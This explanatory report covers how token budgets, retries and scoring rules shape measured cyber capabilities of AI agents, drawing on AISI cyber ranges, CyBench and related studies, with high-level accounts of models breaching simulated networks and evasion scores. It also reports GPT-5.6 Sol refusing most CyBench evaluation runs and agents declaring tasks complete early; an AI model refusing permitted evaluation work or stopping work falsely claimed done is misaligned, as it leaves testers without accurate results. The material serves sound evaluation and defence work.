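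To measure the gain from larger budgets, the researchers first had to establish how many tokens other testers normally allow. This was difficult because 42 of the 61 publications they checked gave no token limit. Where a publication gave only a time or turn limit, the researchers estimated how many tokens their own agents had used by that point. The table shows the average gain from the top of the typical range to the highest budget tested. None of the five benchmarks in the table measures cyber or biology skills.

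| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Highest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
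| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge had a spread between models nearly as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so solving one more changes a model's score by several points.

On HealthBench, using 600 times the usual budget barely improved results. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. In a cyber test, the agent can run an exploit, see that it failed and try something else, whereas a model giving medical advice gets no comparable feedback from its environment.

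The cyber results looked very different from the HealthBench ones. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the success rates of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest of the five, Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get further, and the newest, Mythos Preview, leveled off after completing a large share of the steps.

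Newer models did more with the same token budget on cyber tests. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five attempts succeeded. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty was about 49 percentage points more likely to be within reach of the newest model than of the oldest. On tasks within reach, the newest model also needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. However, the newer models also solved harder tasks, which can still require a large budget, so this efficiency alone is not a reason to lower the cap.

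### Why the gain on coding tests is 1 point or 25%

AISI's July post reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This seems to contradict the June paper, which found only small gains on these two coding benchmarks.

The main reason is that the comparisons start at different budgets. The typical budget for TerminalBench ranges from about 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens, depending on the task's time limit. For SWE-Bench Pro, it ranges from 473,000 to 16 million, depending on the turn limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of each range, where the models had already solved most of the tasks they would solve. AISI started at 1 million, near the bottom of both ranges, so its figure includes improvement that McFadyen and colleagues count as part of a normal budget.

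The budget increases also differ in size. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens is a tenfold increase, while going from 7.3 million to 10 million is an increase of about 37%. The reported gains may also be in different units. The June paper gives percentage points, while the July post says only that performance rose by about 25%, which could mean a relative increase, such as from 52% to 65%.

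On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points, so scores had levelled off by then. Few attempts came close to using the whole 30 million. With correctness feedback, only 0.3% of attempts ran out of tokens. Most of the failures ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, so a larger budget would not have helped them.

A cyber tester can usefully compare the June paper's token budgets with the one the test would otherwise have used. The paper's coding results don't show that a cap of 2.5 million tokens is high enough, because its typical SWE-Bench Pro budget was already more than six times as large.

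### How the cap changes estimates of progress

Governments and developers want to know both how strong cyber capabilities are and how quickly they are growing. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. AISI usually uses an 80% chance, while other evaluators often use 50%.

To estimate a time horizon, AISI assigns each capture-the-flag task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. AISI estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task, which means the model would succeed at about 80% of similar tasks that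 take an expert 16 minutes.

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because an agent generally needs more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI compared the time people need for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. In both sets, a task that takes a person ten times as long required roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Because the comparison used only the lowest token count for each task, those tokens probably went into necessary work and not just into unproductive steps.

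Suppose a successful attempt at a one-hour task takes at least 1 million tokens. By the same rule, a 12-hour task would take at least 6 million to 12 million. A cap of 2.5 million would leave plenty of room for the first task but make the second impossible, however skilled the model. The results would then show a sharp drop in ability between one and 12 hours that was caused by the tester's cap.

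Tasks vary widely around this average. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that take humans eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. With the same cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed the cap. Evaluators can therefore use human time to plan a budget across many tasks, but not to determine how many tokens a particular task needs.

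The token cap greatly affects the estimated time horizon. For the most capable models, AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

A larger token cap also raises the estimated speed of progress, because it increases newer models' time horizons by a larger factor than older models'. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million.

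In February, AISI had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, based on the smaller cap and models released since late 2024. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months. Over a year, time horizons would grow about 6-fold at the first rate and 17-fold at the second. These numbers only illustrate the size of the effect, because the 60% figure covers a shorter period, but a government planning its cyber defenses would care which rate was closer to the truth.

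The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, so the estimate lies outside the range of the data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. When the best models solve nearly all of the long tasks, there are hardly any failures to show where success drops to 80%. In May, AISI wrote that time horizons became impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million-token cap. The July estimates come from a statistical method that can still produce a number in such cases, but the result depends heavily on the method's assumptions.

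AISI had kept the low cap so that it could compare new models with old ones. This is reasonable for measuring a trend, as long as nobody reads the result as the most a model can do. But if newer models benefit more from large budgets, a consistently low cap will understate how fast the most capable models are improving.

### Zero Energy

AISI's newest published range, Zero Energy, shows how large a successful attempt can now be. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results from this simulated company network, which has stronger security than the earlier range, The Last Ones. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own.

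The agent started on a Linux machine with access to the network but no login for it. Its goal was to take administrative control of the part of the network used for research. To prove this, it had to recover a stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the agent no help beyond stating the goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a fault in the test equipment ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

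Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

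These medians show that smaller limits would have turned many successes into failures. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes used about 73 million tokens or more, so with the 50 million that AISI allows for capture-the-flag tasks, its score would have fallen from 100% to 50% or less. A time limit of 24 hours would have turned at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes into failures. It would have affected GPT-6.2 Astra much less because that model is faster, so the newer model would have seemed to have a new ability when much of the difference was speed.

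AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public version.

A router error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. An agent could make its connections look as if they came from inside the network, which let it reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login, but AISI describes their position as similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. An attack from outside would have taken more steps, so 73 million tokens may be too low an estimate for the task AISI meant to set. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version of the range.

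The network was also easier to attack than a well-defended company in some respects. It had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' defenses for stored passwords because it worked poorly in the simulation. But AISI pointed out that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results, so it treats those results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

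### Choosing a budget

The experiments support different budgets for different kinds of cyber test. For capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million tokens per attempt is a sensible minimum for a current model, because every model in the study by McFadyen and colleagues was still improving at that point. For a cyber range like The Last Ones, the budget should start at 100 million or more. A hardened network like Zero Energy needs more, because a typical attempt there uses 73 million tokens and some will need considerably more.

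Raising the token cap adds cost only for attempts that would have failed under the lower cap, because an attempt ends as soon as the agent succeeds. An attempt that finds the flag after 3 million tokens, for example, costs the same whether the cap is 10 million or 50 million. If the tester can't afford the full budget for every task, the tasks that take human experts longest should get it first.

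A tester can use the 50-million-token cap and still continue a trend measured at 2.5 million, because the run logs show which attempts had succeeded by 2.5 million tokens. Attempts by older models stopped at 2.5 million, so to compare those models with newer ones at 50 million, the tester has to run them again while their developers still offer them.

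## Checking whether the budget was large enough

Suppose a model succeeds in 43% of its attempts at a cyber test with a cap of 50 million tokens. The other 57% may have been beyond its ability, or some may have needed more tokens. To judge which is more likely, the tester can check how fast the score was still rising near the cap and what ended each failed attempt.

### Wrong and unfinished answers

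When an answer scores zero, more tokens might have made it correct only if it was unfinished. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives an example from competition mathematics. A small model attempted the same question three times with a cap of 4,096 tokens. It found the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one attempt, gave a wrong answer after 3,032 in another, and was still testing possible answers when it hit the cap in the third.

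Statisticians call the third result censored. The same thing happens when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know those patients survived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live. Jiang and colleagues use methods for censored data to estimate the chances of a right, wrong or unfinished answer at any budget up to the cap, but not beyond it.

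An attempt at a hacking task can also end in three ways. The agent finds the flag, stops without it, or reaches a limit while still working.

### Drawing the capability curve

A capability curve is a graph of score against budget. The tester can calculate it from the token counts at which attempts first succeeded, with failed attempts still counted in the total. McFadyen and colleagues plot the budget on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling takes up the same width. For The Last Ones, where partial progress counts, they record the token count at each milestone.

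The table shows an invented test with 20 tasks and five attempts at each, which makes 100 attempts.

| Budget, in tokens | Succeeded | Ended without success | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 22 | 3 | 75 |
| 10 million | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| 25 million | 40 | 12 | 48 |
| 50 million (the cap) | 43 | 17 | 40 |

To measure how fast a curve is still rising when the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues use this formula:

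growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Dividing by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.30, converts the gain from one doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase. In the example, the score rose from 40% to 43%, so growth at the cap is 3 ÷ 0.30, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues say a curve has reached a plateau when this figure is below 1. The invented model is well above that threshold, although its growth has slowed from about 27 points per tenfold increase between 5 million and 10 million tokens.

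Under the 1-point mark, the success rate can rise by only 0.3 points between half the cap and the full cap. With 100 attempts, a single late success (one in the second half of the budget) adds a full point, enough to rule out a plateau. AISI's capture-the-flag data has 355 attempts per model (71 tasks with five attempts each), so one late success stays just under the mark and two exceed it. In a small test, the absence of late successes is also weak evidence of a plateau. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding between 25 million and 50 million tokens, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no late successes in 100 attempts.

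Easy tasks can hide growth on hard ones, because the model solves the easy tasks early and their part of the curve is flat. If all three late successes in the example came from the five hardest tasks, growth at the cap on those tasks would be about 40 points instead of 10. A tester worried about a capability threshold should therefore draw a separate curve for the hardest tasks.

Testers can use the same formula for spending limits. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity work from start to finish, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 11.0% with $5 per run and 19.2% with $10, a growth rate of about 27 points per tenfold increase in spending. More than half of the Claude Opus runs also hit the cost cap. Both results indicate that $10 was too little to measure what the model could do. The researchers chose that cap to compare models fairly.

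### False plateaus

A curve can go flat because something other than the token budget ended the attempts. In the earlier web server example, 100 turns used 5 million tokens. If the tester allowed 50 million tokens but only 100 turns, no attempt could continue past 5 million, and the curve would be flat from there to the cap. The tester can catch this by counting how many attempts were still running at each budget, as in the table above. A flat curve is evidence of a plateau only where a good number of attempts were still running.

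*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on BOTS v1, a set of defensive tasks in which the agent investigates past attacks using security logs. Doubling the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per run raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A limit of 250 messages per run may have contributed to this plateau, since 8 of 93 runs hit it at the lower cap and 14 at the higher one. But the message limit probably explains only part of the plateau, because the total cost fell from $43.50 to $39.29 when the cap doubled, so most runs were not short of money.

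Time limits can have the same effect. In *CyberGym-E2E*, success rates rose substantially when the limit went from 30 to 60 minutes, but rose less when it went from 60 to 90. If the cost cap also applied to these runs, it may have stopped some of them before they could use the last half hour.

McFadyen and colleagues used a rule that ended runs when answers were repeated, and it stopped many runs before they ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath with correctness feedback, the rule ended 30.3% of runs and only 5.0% ran out of tokens, so a larger token budget alone would have left most of the failures unchanged. On TerminalBench, the rule ended 21.0% of runs and 13.2% ran out of tokens, so a higher cap might have helped in more than a third of the failures. A small language model judged whether answers were the same, and it may have done this better on some benchmarks than on others, which would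 make the rule stricter in some tests.

The feedback an agent receives can also determine whether its curve levels off. On Humanity's Last Exam, the curve for Claude Opus 4 leveled off when the model was not told whether its answers were right, but was still rising at the 5-million-token cap when it was told.

Poor compaction is harder to spot because the log may show only that the agent ran out of tokens, not that it was repeating earlier work. A tester can check for it by starting a new run with a short summary of the lessons from the failed one. *CyberGym-E2E* did this once per failed task, and success rates rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. Some of that gain would have come from any second attempt, so a tester should also start a new run without the summary and compare the results.

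Some agents stop too soon. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a budget of 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable tools. Of 60 runs, 39 ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, after processing 49 of the millions of items. With the token limit turned off, some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short of what the underlying model could do directly. This was not a cyber test, but a tester can run the same check on one by raising the limit for a sample of the runs that hit it and counting how many then succeed.

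### Cost per success

A larger budget can raise the success rate while making each success more expensive. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. The table gives an invented example with 20 attempts at each cap.

| Token cap | Average cost per attempt | Successes | Success rate | Cost per success |
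|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $0.40 | 1 | 5% | $8.00 |
| Medium | $1.50 | 6 | 30% | $5.00 |
| Large | $7.00 | 8 | 40% | $17.50 |

With the small cap, most attempts stop before they can succeed, so nearly all the money goes to failures. The medium cap is large enough for them to succeed. The large cap mostly extends attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or pursued an approach that can't work. It costs an extra $110 and produces two more successes, or $55 for each.

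AISI suggests choosing the budget at the lowest point of this curve to avoid paying for unproductive tokens, but that would be a mistake if the purpose is to find the model's ceiling. In the example, the tester would choose the medium cap and report 30%, although the model can reach at least 40%. The two additional successes could also be on the hardest tasks, which matter most for a capability threshold.

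Cost per success is more useful than success rate for estimating what an attack would cost. A model that succeeds 5% of the time may still be dangerous, because an attacker can run it repeatedly. Irregular points out that cyberattacks require no physical logistics, so the price of another try may be the only remaining barrier. This applies less when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or locks the attacker out.

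The CyBench results show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Kassianik and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with a cap of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. Irregular's formula gives a cost per success of about $0.34 at the lower cap and $0.48 at the higher one. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.03 and $1.45 because they divide the cost of all three attempts per challenge by the number of challenges solved in an average round. Costs per success are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies count successes the same way.

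A low cost per success can also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol initially had the lowest cost in the CyBench comparison, about $0.14 by Irregular's formula, but it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused in 106 of 117 runs, and those refusals cost almost nothing.

### Imposing smaller budgets afterwards

Kassianik and colleagues calculated the $0.80 result for DeepSeek v4 Flash from the logs of completed runs, marking a run as failed if its spending had passed $0.80. Since both scores come from the same runs, luck in one set of attempts can't explain the difference. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, they repeatedly drew random samples from the 39 CyBench challenges and recalculated the gain each time.

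| Model | Score at $0.80 | Full score | Gain, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 45 points per tenfold increase in spending, so its full score is probably well below its ceiling. GPT-5.5 had little left to gain on this test because it already solved most challenges for less than $0.80.

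DeepSeek v4 Pro's original runs had a cap of $0.75, so an $0.80 limit applied afterwards could not change anything. Its zero therefore does not show a plateau.

The method also depends on agents not knowing their budget, as in the CyBench runs. METR (2026) would ideally tell agents their budget and how their work will be scored, but does not know how much difference this makes in practice. A tester who follows that advice needs a separate set of runs for each budget. Telling agents their budget can also cause new failures, since some agents in *Agent in a Bottle* managed their tokens badly.

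Scores can also include runs that failed for technical reasons. MiniMax M3 scored 76.5% on CyBench, with six of its 117 runs counted as failures because of connection problems and similar errors. Excluding those runs would raise the score to about 81%. Kassianik and colleagues included them because they wanted to measure the whole service a customer would use. In a capability test, it makes more sense to rerun them.

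### Forecasting from cheaper runs

If a curve is still rising at the largest budget a tester can run, the measured score is only a lower bound. The tester could try to estimate scores at larger budgets by extending the curve. In the invented test with 100 attempts, if the score kept rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, it would go from 43% at 50 million tokens to 53% at 500 million.

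That forecast is probably too high. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents improved throughout that range, but after a certain point each increase in tokens helped less than the one before. The invented model's gains had already shrunk in the same way, from 27 points to 10.

A forecast can also be far too low, because an agent may never complete a long attack until the budget is large enough for every step. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so anyone extrapolating the completion rate from 10-million-token runs would have predicted zero at any budget.

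The early part of a single run is a particularly poor guide to later progress. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a specialized forecasting program could predict how AI research agents would progress from the first 5% to 20% of a run. None did better than assuming the score would stay the same. The agents' progress came in jumps separated by long flat stretches, and the models predicted improvements that never happened.

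Several runs of the same task were more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol could use them to rank tasks by how much room for improvement remained, and its ranking score rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. A cyber tester could try the same approach to decide which tasks should get a larger budget, but it would not reliably estimate the final score. It may also work less well on capture-the-flag tasks, where the score stays at zero until the agent finds the flag.

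Another approach predicts how many steps an agent will need for a new task. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) bases this prediction on earlier tasks, including those cut off before the agent succeeded. It adjusts the step limit for each new task while keeping the average within a fixed budget. This could give long tasks more steps without raising the total.

Testers can also save money by running fewer attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a program that stops repeating a task once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, including mathematics and writing, it cut the planned number of attempts by 57% to 97%. It requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, since a single rare success may be what testers are looking for. Testers could spend the savings on a higher token cap for the remaining attempts. But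 optstop does not check whether the cap is high enough, so if it is too low, optstop would produce a precise estimate of a score that is too low.

To address that problem, AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to find by checking when a model's reach stops rising with more compute. A task counts as within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, so reach can level off before the average score does. For example, a model might solve a task in two of five attempts with 20 million tokens and in four of five with 50 million. The model is more reliable with the larger budget, but the task is already within its reach with the smaller one.

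Until AISI publishes such budgets, testers can use the time a task takes people as a rough starting point. AISI estimates that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute found no consistent trend over time in the gain per token, so an older model's curve is a poor guide to a new one's, and the tester still has to check the curve again for each new model.

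## Choosing the number of attempts and the scoring rule

Suppose a model with a sufficient token budget finds the flag in two of ten attempts at a hacking task. The tester can report a 20% success rate, or count the task as solved because at least one attempt succeeded. The better choice depends mainly on whether a real attacker could keep trying.

### Calculating pass@k

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this formula for each task and averages the results to get a benchmark's score.

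The tester doesn't know p, only how many attempts succeeded. Putting the observed 20% into the formula gives a pass@5 of 67%. This shortcut gives results that are too low on average, because underestimating p lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The standard estimator, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, avoids the bias:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

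Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number of successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of those choices contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. With k = 1, the formula gives the ordinary success rate of 20%.

The tester needs at least k attempts per task, and preferably more. With exactly k, the estimate for a task can only be 0% or 100%, so one lucky run can move it from one to the other. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag task and reported pass@12 in its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. A task with one success in 16 would score 75% by the formula above. However, the card describes the metric as taken "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the most favorable 12 of the 16 attempts, the same task would score 100%.

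### What an average hides

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@10 scores. On a test with two tasks, one model might always solve the first and never the second, while another solves each task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores 99.9%. A tester therefore can't calculate pass@10 from the average pass@1 and needs the success rate on each task.

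In December 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in CyBench, and o1's pass@1 was 34.5% and its pass@10 was 45%. If o1 had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass@10 would have been about 99%. But it solved at least 12 tasks every time and never solved 22, so extra attempts could help on only a few.

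The scoring rule also affected the comparison with the best older model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a pass@1 of 29.8% and a pass@10 of 35%. The lead for o1 was about 5 points on pass@1 and 10 points on pass@10. Three of the tasks o1 solved were not solved by any other model. Pass@10 gives these three tasks equal credit, although o1 solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one.

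### Other scoring rules

The table compares four ways to score five attempts at a question with a definite answer. The two columns are for models that answer correctly 40% and 60% of the time.

| Scoring rule | 40% model | 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 40% | 60% |
| Pass@5 | 92% | 99% |
| Consensus@5 | 32% | 68% |
| All five correct | 1% | 8% |

The consensus scores assume that every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. Under that assumption, voting raises the score of a model that is usually right and lowers the score of one that is usually wrong. If the wrong answers vary, the right one can win with well under half the votes. Consensus scoring suits some biology questions, but it's hard to apply to a long hacking run. McFadyen and colleagues chose pass@k over consensus partly because several of their benchmarks had no obvious way to decide whether two results were the same.

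Requiring every attempt to succeed measures reliability. OpenAI uses this rule when it tests whether GPT-6 Astra resists attacks meant to bypass its safety training. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks. A model that resists each attack with 99% probability would withstand 100 independent attacks only 37% of the time. The attacker's pass@100, the probability that at least one of the 100 attacks succeeds, would therefore be 63%.

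Some tests combine the two approaches. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) runs each submitted exploit three times with different random values, such as memory locations, and credits an ability only if the exploit demonstrates it in all three runs. But the agent can submit as often as it likes, and one successful submission is enough. An exploit that works 80% of the time would pass on a single submission about half the time, and at least once in three submissions about 88% of the time.

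Best-of-k selection also uses several attempts but counts only the result that a program or another model chooses. A perfect selector would give the same score as pass@k, and a random one would give pass@1. The rule makes sense when someone could use only one result and has an imperfect way to choose it.

Evaluators also have to decide which answers count when an agent submits several within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues normally gave credit if any of the answers was right. In a separate analysis of attempts without correctness feedback, they counted only the first or last answer, which they consider closer to ordinary use. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on medical advice, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to select the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

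### Temperature and independent attempts

Repeated attempts help only if they can turn out differently. US AISI and UK AISI ran o1 and the older models at temperature 1, which means drawing each token at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. They chose this setting because it worked best in simple preliminary tests. At temperature 0, ten attempts could be nearly identical, and pass@10 would then be little higher than pass@1.

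Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the company's small coding model with three other openly available models, each at its developer's recommended settings. The recommended temperature for Llama 4 Maverick is 0, but Meta raised it to 1 in the agentic cyber tests so that the ten attempts would vary. Meta left Qwen3-Coder at 0.7 and restricted it to the most likely tokens. Those settings may be best for a single attempt, but a higher temperature could give a better pass@10, even if it made the average attempt slightly worse.

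Testers can't set the temperature on many newer models, but they can check how much the attempts vary by comparing the agent's first few commands and the approaches it tried. They should also start every attempt with a new copy of the test environment. If an earlier attempt left behind a changed password or a half-finished exploit, the next one would not be independent. Pass@k assumes independent attempts, so a server fault that stops several at once also breaks that assumption.

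### When an attacker can retry

Pass@k fits an attacker who can tell when an attempt has succeeded and loses little when one fails. US AISI and UK AISI used it for tasks where a user could easily check the result and try again. Meta gives a similar reason for reporting pass@10 on its agentic cyber tests, and adds that many of these challenges have more than one solution. Meta reports the average instead for biology and chemistry.

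Both conditions usually hold while an attacker is developing an exploit, because the attacker can run a private copy of the target software, restart it after each crash and see at once whether the exploit works. But Anthropic points out that an attacker may get only one chance to deploy an exploit on someone else's system, so reliability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell. For one flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the publicly known exploits depended on chance, but Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

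A tester can measure exploit development and exploit reliability separately. Pass@k on the development task estimates how likely the model is to produce at least one working exploit in k attempts. Running that exploit many times on fresh copies of the target then estimates how often it would work in a real attack.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole test environments. It reports pass@1 for environments that keep the effects of earlier actions, because the attacker gets only one chance, and pass@k for those where the attacker can start over.

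Many real attacks fall between these cases, because a failed attempt alerts the defenders only some of the time. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success. With free retries, the chance of success within ten attempts is 89%. If each failure has a 30% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, it drops to 45%. If the first failure always locks the attacker out, it is 20%.

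Current models may be weaker at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% success on short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on evasion. These rates don't measure the chance of detection in a real attack, but they are a reason not to assume that an attacker can retry without risking detection. Cyber ranges without active defenders can't test that assumption.

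Pass@k can also understate what a persistent attacker could do. Its attempts are independent, so each one starts with the same prompt and no knowledge of earlier failures. An attacker would probably read the failed run and change the instructions. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, repeatedly refining the prompt was more effective than rerunning the agent with a comparable amount of compute.

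### Guesses, grading errors and shortcuts

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. Ten random guesses will include at least one right answer 94% of the time, so a pass@10 score on such a test is almost useless as a measure of knowledge. Someone using the model to plan an experiment would also have no answer key to check which of the ten answers was right.

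Answer formats that are harder to guess reduce the problem but don't always remove it. SecureBio's virology questions require the model to pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. A model guessing at random among all the possible combinations would have a pass@10 of about 48% on a question with four statements and 1% on one with ten.

Grading errors grow with the number of attempts in the same way. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, a model that never answers correctly would have a pass@10 of about 18%. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o mini graded the answers. They compared its grades with those of two stronger models, which agreed with each other on 99.9% of the answers. GPT-4o mini accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers, which would add at most about half a percentage point to pass@10. It also rejected 12% of the correct answers,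 so it was more likely to make scores too low than too high.

A capture-the-flag grader rarely accepts a wrong flag, but an agent can find the right flag through a fault in the test. If such a shortcut worked in 5% of attempts, the task would have a pass@10 of about 40% even if the model could not solve it properly. When a single success can count for a whole task, the tester should read the transcript of that success.

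Requiring more than one success also helps. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach only after two successes in five attempts. The 5% shortcut would appear at least once in five attempts 23% of the time, but at least twice only 2% of the time. But this rule also discards many real but rare successes, which could matter for a capability threshold.

### What published cyber tests count

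The table compares the average success rate with the share of tasks solved at least once in three cyber tests.

| Test | Model | Average attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench, ten attempts | o1 | 34.5% | 45% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 60% |
| CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 90% |

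SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. It has 262 challenges built from 19 programs, and a model must meet all six objectives to solve a challenge. The pass@4 scores come from OpenAI's system card, and the first-attempt scores come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every challenge, its pass@4 would have been about 96%. The actual 68.7% suggests that many challenges were beyond it and more attempts would have added little.

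OpenAI also counts the tokens from all four attempts when it reports pass@4, so readers can see how many tokens the repeated attempts use. Astra reached its higher score with about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

CyScenarioBench is Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The number solved at least once matters more for an attacker who has time to retry, while the average matters more for one who has a single opportunity. Irregular doesn't say how many attempts each scenario got, so readers can't tell how much retrying the nine successes required.

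ExploitBench pools partial as well as complete results across attempts. Suppose two attempts each demonstrate six of the 16 abilities, with four in common. Together they cover eight abilities and score 50%, although each alone would score 38%. In OpenAI's version, any attempt that achieves full code execution earns credit for all 16 abilities on that flaw. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead plots the average share of abilities demonstrated per attempt, so its ExploitBench figures are not comparable with OpenAI's.

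Lee and Brumley originally pooled three attempts per flaw to find out whether a model could demonstrate an ability at all. They had run the Anthropic models five times, but used only three of those runs in the main results so that these models would not have two more chances on every flaw than the other developers' models.

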